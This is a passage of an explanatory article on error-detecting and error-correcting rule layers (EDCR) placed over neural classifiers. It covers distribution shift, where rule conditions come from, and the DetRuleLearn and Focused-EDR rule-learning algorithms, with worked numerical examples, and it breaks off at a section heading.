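# Symbolic rule layers that detect and correct the errors of trained neural classifiers under distribution shift

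## What a rule layer does to a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that takes data such as a photograph, a month of prices or the GPS track of a journey, and returns a label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers for such data are neural networks. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its labels mostly match the ones people gave to a set of examples. After that, the weights usually stay fixed, and the network applies whatever regularities it learned to new data.

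A trained classifier will mislabel some inputs, and usually more of them when the new data differ from the training data. Retraining on newer examples is the obvious remedy, but it requires labelled data, computing time and access to the weights, and an organisation that rents a model over the internet may lack all of these. A *rule layer* leaves the trained network, here called the *base model*, unchanged and checks each output against logical rules that accept, reject or replace the label. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "run-time error detection" for techniques that catch wrong predictions before they lead to system failures, and a rule layer is one such technique. Most of the direct research on rule layers concerns one method, error detecting and correcting rules (EDCR), which learns the rules from data.

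### What a classifier returns, and how to score it

A neural classifier typically computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. A low score can be a warning sign, but Mohseni and colleagues caution that in complex networks these scores do not fully represent the model's uncertainty and cannot guarantee advance warning of a failure. That is one reason to look for evidence outside the network.

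Three measures recur throughout this literature. Suppose that a base model labels 1,000 GPS tracks by mode of travel, and that 120 of them were really bus journeys. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Really a bus | Really something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model outputs "bus" | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Base model outputs another class | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of "bus" labels that are right, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. *Recall* is the share of real bus journeys that the model finds, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a model needs both to be high for a good F1. A model that labelled every track "bus" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.12 and an F1 of only 0.21.

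### Three ways the data can change

Scores like these normally come from test data that resemble the training data. Real use often breaks that resemblance, and it matters how.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. For GPS tracks, the cause might be a new phone that records a position every thirty seconds instead of every two.

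In *label shift*, the classes keep their appearance but change in frequency. Mohseni and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer, when the disease is rare, and is then used on winter patients. In the table's example, if the number of bus journeys halves to 60 and the model treats buses and non-buses as before, it finds 40 of the 60 and mislabels about 21 other tracks as buses. Recall is still 0.67, but precision drops from 0.80 to about 0.65.

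New classes may also appear, for example when a city opens a tram line. A base model trained without tram journeys has no label for them, so its output for a tram journey is wrong, however high the score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves the name *semantic shift* for this case, while other authors also use it when the meaning of an existing label changes. The three changes often occur together. For example, a model may be moved to a city with different roads, fewer buses and a tram.

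### One track, from "bus" to "train"

For example, a commuter's phone might record a GPS track on a train. Software computes speeds, accelerations and changes of heading from the GPS points, and the base model uses these to label the track "bus". The label is wrong but reasonable, since the train ran smoothly and stopped at intervals.

The rule layer now evaluates its *conditions*, which are statements that are either true or false of the track. Suppose it has two conditions, and both are true: the speed exceeded 120 kilometres an hour at some point, and the points follow a railway line on the map. The *detection rule* for "bus" lists excessive speed as a sign of error, so the layer replaces the label with "unknown". The process may stop there, with a person or a slower program taking over, or a *correction rule* may assign a new label. The correction rule for "train" applies to tracks that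 the base model labelled "bus" and that follow a railway, so it labels this track "train". If the track had followed a motorway instead, no correction rule would have applied and the label would have remained "unknown".

This order of detecting, erasing and reassigning is standard. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025), a review of the method and its theory, describes detection as the first step both in learning the rules and in using them. Only a sample that has lost a label can receive a new one. With two classes the steps merge, because erasing one label leaves only the other. In *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* (Lee, Ngu and colleagues, 2024), the classes are "spike" and "no spike", and detecting an error in a "no spike" label changes it directly to "spike".

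Erasing labels can lower recall, because some of the erased labels may be correct. Suppose the detection rule fires on 15 of the 100 "bus" labels in the table, and that 12 of those were wrong and 3 were right (a glitch in the GPS signal can make a real bus appear to leap forward). Of the remaining 85 labels, 77 are right. Precision rises from 0.80 to 0.91, and recall falls from 0.67 to 0.64. Detection alone can never raise recall, because it only removes labels. Only correction can do that, and in this example any gain would be in recall for trains.

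The detector can also be scored, with "the base model was wrong" as the class to find. Here it flagged 15 labels, 12 of which were among the 20 actual errors, giving a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.60 and an *error F1* of 0.69. Papers on EDCR report both kinds of F1, which are easy to confuse. A layer with a high error F1 detects mistakes well but may still be unable to replace them with better labels.

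### How to read a rule

The papers write their rules in the notation of first-order logic. The detection rule for "bus", with both conditions included, would look like this:

`error_bus(X) ← pred_bus(X) ∧ (cond_fast(X) ∨ cond_rail(X))`

X stands for any sample, in this case any track. The arrow means "if", so the conclusion stands on the left (the *head* of the rule) and the requirements on the right (the *body*). The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In words: the label "bus" is an error for track X if the base model predicted "bus" for X and X was too fast for a bus or followed a railway. One true condition is enough. The correction rule is shorter:

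`corr_train(X) ← pred_bus(X) ∧ cond_rail(X)`

The rule relabels X as "train" if the base model predicted "bus" and X followed a railway. A full correction rule for "train" may use "or" to join many such pairs of a predicted class and a condition. When there are many alternatives, authors write one large ∨ over a named set, usually DC for the conditions in a detection rule and CC for the pairs in a correction rule. Some papers use "assign" instead of "pred".

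Conditions can also come from the base model's own output. Shakarian and colleagues use the example of a car classifier that returns both a make and a country. If it outputs "toyota" and "us", the two labels clash, and a detection rule can treat "us" as the condition under which "toyota" is an error. A correction rule can then replace "toyota" with "dodge". Either label could be the wrong one, so labelled examples are needed to determine which, and they may show that it is usually the make.

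Although it is written in logical form, a rule of this kind is a statistical generalisation. The "bus" rule above removed three correct labels along with the twelve wrong ones, with no indication that some removals were less certain than others. Lee and colleagues list this among the shortcomings of their system, whose results are deterministic and carry no probabilities. However, a user can see exactly which condition led to a rejection. An older approach, which trains a second neural network to predict the first one's failures, does not normally offer that.

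### What the layer needs

A rule layer needs the base model's outputs, a set of samples with known labels, and a list of candidate conditions. People usually design the conditions or take them from other models, and an algorithm then selects the ones that signal errors for each class. According to Syracuse University's *Error Detection Rules*, the labelled samples are usually the same ones that trained the base model. Reusing them is convenient, but a network tends to make fewer mistakes on its own training data, which leaves fewer to learn from. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) reports needing only about 100 samples, with conditions that an expert had chosen by hand.

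The rule layer does not usually need the classifier's weights. Shakarian and colleagues say that the base model need not be neural, although every study they review used a neural one. However, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) replaces hand-written conditions with ones computed from embeddings, the vectors a network uses internally to represent an input, so someone who receives only labels from a rented model could not use that version.

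### Where the method came from, and why its authors call it "metacognitive"

Xi and colleagues introduced EDCR in 2023 for classifying modes of travel from GPS tracks, and reported gains even on modes missing from the training data. Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, applied its error detection to images, including some 9,400 pictures of military vehicles with a coarse label such as "tank" and a fine one such as "T-72". Their rules flag a coarse label that does not fit the fine one, and vice versa. Lee and colleagues applied the method to the prices of cobalt, copper, magnesium and nickel, with the outputs of other networks as conditions in the rules. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025) uses learned error rules to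 choose among several models in an unfamiliar environment, instead of relying on a single base model.

The work on language models changes what happens after detection. Yang and colleagues had a small model translate word problems into equations. When a rule detected an error, they sent the problem to a stronger model with a description of what looked wrong. Re-prompting in only about a third of cases kept over 90% of the accuracy gained by re-prompting every time. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) reports a precision of 0.488 for the detector and an accuracy of 0.877 for the whole system, so about half of the detector's alarms were false. A false alarm here mostly just adds one query, although the second model can still replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The same precision would be hard to accept if each false alarm erased a good label.

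The word "metacognitive" comes from psychology. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues define metacognition in *Metacognitive AI* (2024) as reasoning about an agent's own internal processes. Psychologists separate an object level, where a person perceives or solves problems, from a meta level that monitors how well this is going. By analogy, the base model is the object level and the rules are the meta level. A condition corresponds to a "cue", a quick signal that something may be wrong, like the feeling of having given a wrong answer. Shakarian calls the rules "a metacognitive wrapper" in the keynote talk *Artificial Metacognition* (2026).

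The analogy with metacognition is loose. A speed limit for buses is a fact about buses, and checking it doesn't require looking at the network's internal processes. Psychologists also count the control of effort as part of metacognition, which means deciding how much time or memory a problem deserves. *Position* (Chuprov, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which Shakarian co-wrote, states that self-monitoring and error correction are not enough to count as metacognition. By that standard, most EDCR systems cover only the monitoring half. The language-model version comes closest to covering both halves, since it decides when to pay for a stronger model.

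Paulo Shakarian, formerly of Arizona State University and now at Syracuse University, co-wrote the travel, image, price and language-model studies and the main theoretical review. Several of his co-authors also worked on more than one of these papers. This small group has therefore chosen most of the conditions, datasets and comparison methods, so agreement among its studies is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

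## The conditions that rules are built from

A rule layer can catch an error only if at least one of its conditions is true for it. The algorithm in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) chooses conditions from a given set of candidates and cannot add new ones. If the base model wrongly labels 20 trajectories "bus" and 8 of them meet none of the candidate conditions, the detector can catch at most 12, so its recall cannot exceed 12/20, or 0.60.

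The list of conditions people choose limits how well the rule layer can perform. So far, they have taken these conditions from domain knowledge, labels at another level of a hierarchy, other models, and distances between embeddings.

### Domain knowledge

Hand-written checks on a model's output predate EDCR. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) proposes small functions that flag possible errors, such as an object in a video rapidly changing class. Such checks can find errors that a model makes with high confidence, which a monitor based on the model's own uncertainty would miss. EDCR adds a selection step, so a designer can propose checks without knowing which work for which class.

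For GPS tracks, Xi and colleagues used a condition that is true when a track's speed exceeds a limit based on the maximum in the labelled training data. If the limit for buses is the highest speed of any real bus journey in those data, the condition can never remove a correct "bus" label there. However, a single GPS glitch that makes one bus in the training data appear to travel at 300 kilometres an hour would raise the limit so far that hardly any train would exceed it.

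Rule conditions for images draw on other kinds of knowledge. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, generated aerial pictures of a city in a drone simulator and trained six object detectors, each on 1,000 pictures with one dominant kind of weather, or with none. An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a class, here pedestrian, vehicle, nature or construction. The rule conditions included "Pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap" and a check for green colour inside the box.

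On test pictures with mixed weather, the benefit depended heavily on the detector. For the detector trained in clear weather, precision on the first test set rose from 0.35 to 0.62, while recall fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. For the snow and dust detectors, precision rose by 0.02 and recall fell by 0.05, which left F1 slightly lower. For the maple-leaf, rain and fog detectors, all scores stayed the same to two decimal places on all three test sets. These detectors made many errors, with precision between 0.40 and 0.61, but the learned rules flagged almost none of them.

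A hand-written condition may also need information that is unavailable in a new place. One condition in later work by the same group tests whether the centre of a pedestrian's bounding box lies on the street, which requires a map of which pixels are street. Another compares a box's area with the training average for its class, and that average would be too large if the drone flew higher.

Domain knowledge can be far more elaborate than a speed limit. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a check on a model that predicts the position, size and heading of another vehicle. The check simulates the radar reflections that such a vehicle would produce, then measures how far the real reflections lie from the simulated ones. A rule condition could test whether that distance exceeds a cut-off. This requires a physical model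 of the sensor, which few applications have.

### Labels at another level of a hierarchy

For images with both a coarse and a fine label, Kricheli and colleagues treated every fine label as a candidate condition for every coarse label, and vice versa. One of their rules marks "tank" as an error if the fine label is anything other than T-14, T-62, T-64, T-72, T-80 or T-90. Because a clash between the two labels means that at least one is wrong, the algorithm can recover most of the hierarchy from labelled images, without anyone writing it down beforehand. When the researchers replaced the labels of some fine classes with incorrect ones, the quality of the recovered hierarchy declined gradually.

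These conditions cannot mark an error that is consistent across both levels. If the base model labels a T-72 as "T-80" and "tank", the two labels agree and there is nothing to flag. The published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how common this is:

| Test images | Total | Wrong fine label | Clashing labels | Largest share of fine errors that clashes can mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 1,621 | about 740 | 126 | 17% |
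| ImageNet (50 classes) | 2,100 | about 299 | 25 | 8% |
| OpenImage (36 classes) | 12,002 | about 5,079 | 362 | 7% |

The true shares may be even lower, because in some clashes only the coarse label is wrong. On the military vehicles, a detector that used only clashes could reach an error F1 of at most 0.29, even with no false alarms. The full method reached 0.83, so most of its detections must have come from its remaining conditions, which used other models.

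### Other models

Xi and colleagues trained an extra classifier for each mode of travel, which predicts only whether a track belongs to that mode. If the base model labels a track "bus" but the classifier for trains labels it a train, the conflict may signal an error. Kricheli and colleagues also used complete second classifiers with a different architecture, which performed worse than the base model. A weaker model can still be useful, because it only has to be right on some of the samples where the base model is wrong, and the labelled data show which of its labels are informative.

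This approach needs no knowledge of buses or tanks, but it needs training data and computing time for every additional model. It cannot detect mistakes that the models share. Suppose the base model mislabels 100 samples out of 1,000. A second model with the same error rate and independent errors would be right on about 90 of those 100. If it instead gave the same wrong label as the base model on 60 of them, it could expose at most 40.

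Models often make the same errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports positive correlations between the errors of all the models it compared on tabular data, with a strong correlation between two neural networks. Models that shared highly predictive inputs also tended to fail together. Extra classifiers with the base model's architecture and training data are a convenient but risky source of conditions, because they may repeat the base model's errors.

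In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, Leiva, Ma and colleagues paired a vehicle detector for colour photographs with one for infrared images, both trained on the same scenes. About 13% of the infrared detector's outputs were wrong, but the two detectors gave conflicting classes to the same object at a rate of only 0.0002, so disagreement between them could reveal almost none of those errors.

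### Distances between embeddings

The same paper mainly proposes computing conditions from the base model's embeddings. It builds on *LVP-CLIP* (2024), in which Ma, Ren and colleagues worked on models that must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They classified an image by comparing its embedding with those of training images instead of with text labels, and called the stored references a *Label Vector Pool*. Leiva, Ma and colleagues use such pools to detect errors.

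They again trained six object detectors on the simulated city, one for each kind of weather, but with a newer network design. The procedure for each detector is as follows:

1. Record the embedding of every box that the detector draws in its training pictures. The embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers from the second-to-last layer of the part of the network that assigns the class.
2. For each class, divide the embeddings into three clusters with *k-means*. This algorithm assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until they settle. The three averages are the *prototypes* of the class. A single prototype could be a poor summary, since a vehicle looks different from different angles.
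3. For any box, calculate the straight-line distance from its embedding to every prototype of every class. Four classes with three prototypes each give 12 distances.
4. For each class, train a *random forest* on these distances. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data, and here it returns the probability that the label is wrong. A training box counts as an error unless it matches a real object of the same class, with a shared area of at least half their combined area.
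5. Compare this probability with a grid of thresholds. Each threshold supplies one condition, such as "the error probability is at least 0.7".

For example, a box labelled "vehicle" might have an embedding unusually close to the prototypes for "construction", and the forest might return a score of 0.72. If the thresholds are spaced 0.1 apart, the conditions for 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would then be true, and the condition for 0.8 would be false. A score that passes one threshold also passes all the lower ones, so joining several of these conditions with "or" has the same effect as using the lowest threshold alone. Each learned rule therefore amounts to a single cut-off for one detector and one class.

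This approach needs the embeddings and the labelled training images, but no street maps or assumptions about object size. Each detector has its own embedding space, so prototypes from one do not work for another, and six detectors with four classes require 24 forests. The conditions will miss an error whose embedding looks typical of the class the detector assigned. Hand-written rules caught some mistakes of position and context that the embeddings did not reveal.

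### What the matching scores show

Leiva, Ma and colleagues compared the new conditions with hand-written ones, using the same later step to merge the labels of the six detectors. The final F1 scores were almost identical. On one test set, they were 0.7538 with the new conditions and 0.7534 with the hand-written ones. On the test set with the largest gap, they were 0.3420 and 0.3438.

Taken alone, the error detector is much less impressive. Its average precision is 0.74 and its average recall 0.19, for an error F1 of 0.31. For every 100 errors, it finds 19 and raises about 7 false alarms. Recall ranges from 0.13 for the snow detector to 0.25 for those trained in clear weather and among maple leaves. (A rule with a lower threshold would find more errors, at the cost of more false alarms.)

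The component misses four errors out of five but still matches conditions written by people, most likely because the final score hardly depends on the conditions. A simple vote among the six detectors, with no error rules, had an average F1 of 0.64 over all 15 test sets, against 0.63 for the exact version of the full method. When one detector is wrong, the other five can often outweigh it, whether or not a rule flags the mistake. The most direct test would be to run the merging step without any error rules, but none of the ten methods in the study's full comparison does this.

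A count of the flagged boxes supports this reading. On one test set, at one setting of the rule learner, both kinds of rule flagged the same 405 boxes. The embedding rules alone flagged another 3,347 and the hand-written rules alone another 4,921, so they agreed on less than 5% of the flagged boxes. If they remove almost entirely different labels and lead to the same F1, the later step is probably compensating for both. Combining the two kinds of rule did not help either, and on the hardest test set F1 fell from about 0.34 to 0.33.

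Before merging the labels, the researchers also removed one difficulty of real use from the test by deleting every box that matched no real object. They could do this only because they had the correct answers. A deployed system would have to find these boxes itself, and the researchers leave that problem to future work.

A designer could therefore skip the hand-written conditions on this benchmark without lowering the final score, but the two kinds of condition may not be equally good at detecting errors. A task with a single base model would be a harder test, because no other models could make up for errors that the conditions miss.

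### Whether a rule over a forest's score is still interpretable

If the rule layer rejects "bus" because the track follows a railway, the user can check that reason on a map. A rejection of "vehicle" because the error probability is at least 0.7 gives the user only a number, which a large collection of decision trees computes from 12 distances in a 1,024-dimensional space. Neither the trees nor the dimensions have names in ordinary language.

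In this respect the method resembles the opaque error predictors that rule layers were meant to improve on. *MetaErr* (2026), for instance, trains a second neural network to predict how likely the base model is to be wrong on a given input, using only the base model's predictions on a set of labelled examples. The random forest makes much the same prediction, and the logical rule adds a cut-off.

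The logical form still has some practical value. An engineer can see each cut-off, change it for one class without affecting the others, and combine it with hand-written conditions in the same program. A user could also look at the training pictures closest to each prototype to get some idea of what it represents. But the rule states only the condition under which the layer rejects a label, and the reason for the rejection remains inside the forest.

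### Finding readable descriptions with inductive logic programming

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) can find readable conditions without anyone having to guess them. An ILP program takes facts about examples labeled positive or negative and searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones, usually with some tolerance for noise.

Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, applied ILP to the errors of vision models. A *slice* is a group of data with shared attributes, and slice discovery is the search for slices on which a model does badly. The researchers marked misclassified images as positive examples and correctly classified ones as negative, so that the resulting rules described failures. They first converted each image into a *scene graph*, a list of the objects in it with attributes such as shape, colour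 and direction. One of the rules, slightly simplified, was:

`hard(S) ← contains(S,V) ∧ utility_bike(V) ∧ yellow(V) ∧ rubber(V) ∧ south(V)`

The rule means that scene S is hard for the model if it contains a yellow rubber utility bike facing south. An EDCR detection rule joins its conditions with "or", so each condition has to be informative by itself. ILP can join attributes with "and", so it can find combinations that are informative even when no single attribute is.

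To test the method, Collevati and colleagues deliberately made certain vehicles, including utility bikes, very rare in a training set of 10,000 computer-generated pictures. The model then found only 80% of the vehicles in the class "urban bicycle", and the ILP rules pointed to utility bikes facing north or south. After the researchers added new pictures of the rare vehicles and continued training, recall rose to 94%, then to 98% after a second round. On photographs of 11 kinds of vehicle, the first round raised overall accuracy from 80.32% to 90.55%, although accuracy for vans fell from 88% to 85.75%.

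These gains show that extra pictures of rare vehicles help. They are weaker evidence for ILP, because any method that named the same vehicles would have led to the same pictures, and the researchers knew in advance which weaknesses existed. The three ILP programs they tried also gave uneven results. On the generated pictures, FOLD-R++ identified the problem in all nine weak classes, while Popper missed three. On the photographs, Popper succeeded in only one of four classes. FastLAS succeeded in all four, but on the generated pictures it exceeded the one-hour time limit for three classes when given all the validation data. None of the rules could express a relation between objects, such as a bicycle next to a car.

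The researchers used their rules to guide retraining, and turning them into conditions for a rule layer would be difficult. Every incoming image would need a scene graph. For the generated pictures, these graphs came from the correct annotations. For the photographs, a language model drafted them and people corrected them. A condition such as "contains a utility bike" also requires a reliable way to recognise utility bikes, which the base model lacks.

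Readable descriptions can also mislead. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret the output of slice discovery tools, warns that a model may do well on some of the images that match a slice's description. An ILP program partly guards against this, because it tests each rule against images that the model classified correctly. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead scores how strongly each image or region fits a proposed description. It counts the description as a systematic weakness only if the model's error rises consistently with that score.

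## Learning rules that detect errors

Once people have supplied a list of candidate conditions, an algorithm must work out which ones signal errors for which class. Xi and colleagues learn one detection rule for each class. For "drive", their label for travel by car, the rule has this form:

`error_drive(X) ← pred_drive(X) ∧ ⋁_{j ∈ DC} cond_j(X)`

As with the "bus" rule, one true condition from the set DC is enough to trigger this one. The rule's form is fixed, so learning it means choosing which conditions to include in DC.

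A good set of conditions removes many wrong labels and few right ones. For each class, Xi and colleagues aim to find the conditions that maximise precision while lowering recall by no more than ε, a *recall budget* that the user sets in advance. Without this limit, an algorithm could push precision close to 1 by erasing all but a few labels that are very likely to be right.

### What one condition does to precision and recall

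Suppose that a base model labels 200 tracks "drive" and that 150 of these labels are right, which gives a precision of 0.75. The data contain 180 real car journeys, so recall is 150/180, or 0.833. One candidate condition is true if the track pauses at several bus stops. It holds for 30 of the 200 tracks, and 24 of those 30 labels are wrong. (All the counts for "drive" in this example are invented.)

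The *support* of the rule, s, is the share of "drive" labels for which the condition holds, here 30/200, or 0.15. Its *confidence*, c, is the share of those 30 labels that are errors, here 24/30, or 0.8. If the rule layer erases them, 170 labels remain, and 144 of those are right. Precision rises from 0.75 to 0.847. Recall falls from 150/180 to 144/180, a loss of 6/180, or 0.033.

Xi and colleagues proved that support and confidence determine both changes. With P for the original precision and R for the original recall:

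- gain in precision = s / (1 − s) × (c + P − 1)
- loss of recall = (1 − c) × s × R / P

For the bus-stop condition, the first formula gives 0.15/0.85 × 0.55, or 0.097, which is the rise from 0.75 to 0.847. The second gives 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.833/0.75, or 0.033.

Both formulas come from counting. If the model assigns a label N times, the rule erases s·N labels, of which (1 − c)·s·N were correct. That leaves N − s·N labels, of which P·N − (1 − c)·s·N are correct. The new precision is the second number divided by the first, and subtracting P from it gives the first formula. The drop in recall is the six correct labels the rule erased divided by the number of real car journeys, 180, which equals N·P/R.

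The second formula is Theorem 2 in the paper. Theorem 1 is a simpler statement about the first formula, that the gain in precision is at most c·s. In the example, c·s is 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12, and the actual gain is 0.097. The product c·s is the number of errors caught divided by the number of labels, 24/200. The gain equals c·s only when the rule catches every error.

The theorem holds for rules of any support, although Xi and colleagues state it only for rules whose support is at most 1 − P. The proof only needs c·s to be no larger than 1 − P, which is always true because a rule cannot catch more errors than there are. In an early version of their proof, Xi and colleagues mistakenly called c·s a lower bound on the gain. The bus-stop condition is a counterexample, and they corrected the mistake in the later version.

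Shakarian and colleagues rederived these results with conditional probabilities to make clear that the results do not assume independence. Their version also shows that a condition raises precision exactly when the error rate among the labels it flags is higher than 1 − P, the error rate among all labels of that class.

This requirement is easy to meet. In the example, any condition with a confidence above 0.25 would raise precision. If a condition holds for 40 "drive" labels and only 12 of them are errors, erasing all 40 raises precision from 0.75 to 0.7625 but lowers recall from 0.833 to 0.678. If the base model's precision were 0.95, a rule could be wrong nine times out of ten and still raise precision. The recall budget is meant to exclude such conditions.

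### Why overlapping conditions make the choice difficult

Choosing a single condition would be easy, but a rule can combine several, and conditions often flag the same tracks. For example, if a track pauses at bus stops, an extra classifier trained to recognise buses is also likely to classify it as a bus journey. The second condition adds nothing when it flags an error that the first has already caught.

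This kind of diminishing return is called *submodularity*. A function of a set is submodular if adding an item to a larger set never increases the function's value by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the larger one. POS, the number of errors a rule catches, and NEG, the number of correct labels it erases, are both submodular functions of the rule's set of conditions. Both are zero when the rule has no conditions, and neither can fall as conditions are added.

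The learner chooses a set of conditions that makes POS as large as possible while keeping NEG within a limit. This is a "Submodular Cost Submodular Knapsack" problem, which resembles packing a knapsack with items that overlap in both value and weight. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because 50 conditions have more than a thousand trillion subsets.

Maximising POS differs slightly from maximising precision. A rule that catches 24 errors has a c·s of 0.12 whether it erases 6 correct labels or 26, but precision is 0.847 with 6 erased and 0.827 with 26. The limit on NEG keeps this difference small. When the number of correct labels lost is fixed, catching more errors always raises precision.

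### DetRuleLearn step by step

Xi and colleagues' algorithm, *DetRuleLearn*, is greedy, meaning it takes the best available condition at each step and never revisits earlier choices. It first converts the recall budget into the maximum number of correct labels the rule may erase, which is ε times the number of true members of the class. With ε at 0.05 and 180 real car journeys, the rule may erase at most 9 correct "drive" labels.

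Suppose there are four candidate conditions:

| Condition | Errors flagged | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The track pauses at several bus stops | 24 | 6 |
| An extra classifier labels the track "bus" | 20 | 3 |
| The track follows a railway | 10 | 2 |
| The speed never exceeds 40 km/h | 28 | 14 |

The bus-stop condition and the bus classifier have 18 errors and 2 correct labels in common. The railway condition has no overlap with either. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

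1. It excludes the speed condition, because 14 correct labels exceed the budget of 9. Among the other three, the bus-stop condition catches the most errors, so the rule starts with that one: 24 errors and 6 correct labels.
2. The bus classifier would now add only 2 new errors and 1 correct label, and the railway condition would add 10 errors and 2 correct labels. The railway condition enters the rule, for a total of 34 errors and 8 correct labels.
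3. The bus classifier still fits the budget, so it enters too. The total is now 36 errors and 9 correct labels.
4. The speed condition remains too expensive, and the algorithm stops.

The finished rule erases 45 labels. Of the 155 that remain, 141 are correct, so precision is 0.910. Recall falls by 0.05, the maximum allowed, to 141/180, or 0.783.

The greedy algorithm can also choose a worse rule. If ε is 0.035, the budget is 6 correct labels. The bus-stop condition still catches the most errors, so the algorithm adds it first, which uses the entire budget. The bus classifier and the railway condition would together have caught 30 errors instead of 24, and erased 5 correct labels instead of 6. That rule would have been better for both precision and recall, but the algorithm cannot choose it after adding the bus-stop condition.

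The early version by Xi and colleagues includes a guarantee that c·s will be at least 1/|C| of the best possible value, where |C| is the number of candidate conditions. With 100 candidates, that is 1% of the best value. The algorithm's first step alone meets this bound, because the best set cannot catch more errors than its members catch separately in total, and the algorithm could have started with any of those members. The guarantee is therefore little evidence that the final rule is good, and the practical case for DetRuleLearn depends on its speed and measured results. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of samples and, at worst, to the square of the number of conditions.

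The published procedure also keeps adding conditions until no remaining condition fits the budget, without checking whether the next one helps. If the budget still allowed the rule to flag one more correct label, the procedure would add a condition that flagged one correct label and no errors.

Xi and colleagues tested the budget with one of their GPS models, on test data that resembled the training data. Recall never fell by more than ε, and it often fell by much less. Larger values of ε led to higher precision and lower recall, as the formulas predict. However, the tests also applied correction rules, which can restore some lost recall, so the results do not show the effect of the detector alone. The value of ε that gave the best F1 score varied by class, and the researchers suggest a separate budget for each class as future work. The budget could then be tight for classes whose members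 must not be missed and looser where false positives do more harm.

### Optimising for detected errors instead of precision

Kricheli and colleagues pointed out that DetRuleLearn maximises the precision of a class, but researchers often judge it by how well it detects errors. Once the algorithm reaches its limit on lost recall, it rejects every condition that would remove another correct label, however many errors that condition would catch.

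The speed condition in the example shows the difference. Suppose that adding it to the rule DetRuleLearn found would flag 10 more errors and 8 more correct labels. The rule would then catch 46 of the 50 errors instead of 36. It would be a better detector, with an error F1 of 0.814 instead of 0.758, but it would erase 17 correct labels, almost twice what the budget allows.

Kricheli and colleagues' version, *Focused-EDR*, therefore drops the recall budget and tries to maximise the error F1 directly. For each class, it looks for the set of conditions with the highest value of

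POS / (BOD + FP)

POS is again the number of errors caught. BOD is the number of labels the rule flags, rightly or wrongly, and FP is the number of errors the base model made for this class, which is constant. For the bus-stop condition alone, the ratio is 24 / (30 + 50), or 0.3. The error F1 is always twice this ratio, here 0.6, so the set that maximises one also maximises the other.

POS and BOD are both submodular and remain so when a constant is added, so the expression is a ratio of two submodular functions. An approximate method for optimizing such ratios already existed. Kricheli and colleagues adapted it into a greedy algorithm that, at each step, adds the condition that flags the fewest new labels per new error caught.

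For "drive", the algorithm adds the bus classifier first, because it flags 23 labels to catch 20 errors, or 1.15 labels per error. The railway condition is next, at 1.20. The bus-stop condition would have flagged 1.25 labels per error at the start, but it overlaps with the bus classifier, so when it is added it flags 10 more labels to catch 6 more errors, or 1.67. The speed condition is last, at 1.80. This order assumes that the speed condition's ratio was still above 1.67 before the bus-stop condition was added. The algorithm records the rule after each addition, stops when no remaining condition catches a new error, and returns the recorded rule with the highest error F1. Here the error F1 rises with each addition, from 0.548 to 0.706, 0.758 and 0.814, so the algorithm keeps all four conditions.

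This last step lets the algorithm discard conditions that lower the error F1. A new condition raises the error F1 only if the share of errors among its newly flagged labels is more than half the current error F1. If a fifth condition flagged 1 more error and 9 more correct labels, the error F1 would fall from 0.814 to 0.764, and the algorithm would return the rule without that condition.

The three rules compare as follows:

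| Rule for "drive" | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct labels erased | Precision | Recall | Error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.833 | – |
| Bus stops only | 24 | 6 | 0.847 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| DetRuleLearn, ε = 0.05 | 36 | 9 | 0.910 | 0.783 | 0.758 |
| Focused-EDR | 46 | 17 | 0.971 | 0.739 | 0.814 |

The choice between DetRuleLearn and Focused-EDR depends on what happens to a flagged label. If a person reviews the label, or if the rules serve as constraints for further training, catching more errors may be worth the extra false alarms. If the layer erases the label, a user who needs to find most car journeys has reason to prefer DetRuleLearn, because Focused-EDR has no setting that limits the loss of recall.

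Both algorithms can learn rules from coincidences, since neither requires a minimum support. If a condition unrelated to errors holds for just 2 of the 200 "drive" labels, the chance that both labels are wrong is about 6%, so a list of 100 such conditions would contain around six that look perfect. DetRuleLearn would accept them because they don't reduce recall on the labelled data, and Focused-EDR would add them first. On new tracks of the same kind, each would erase about three correct labels for every error. Designers can reduce the risk by proposing fewer conditions or by checking the learned rules on separate data.

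### Near-perfect scores on GPS tracks

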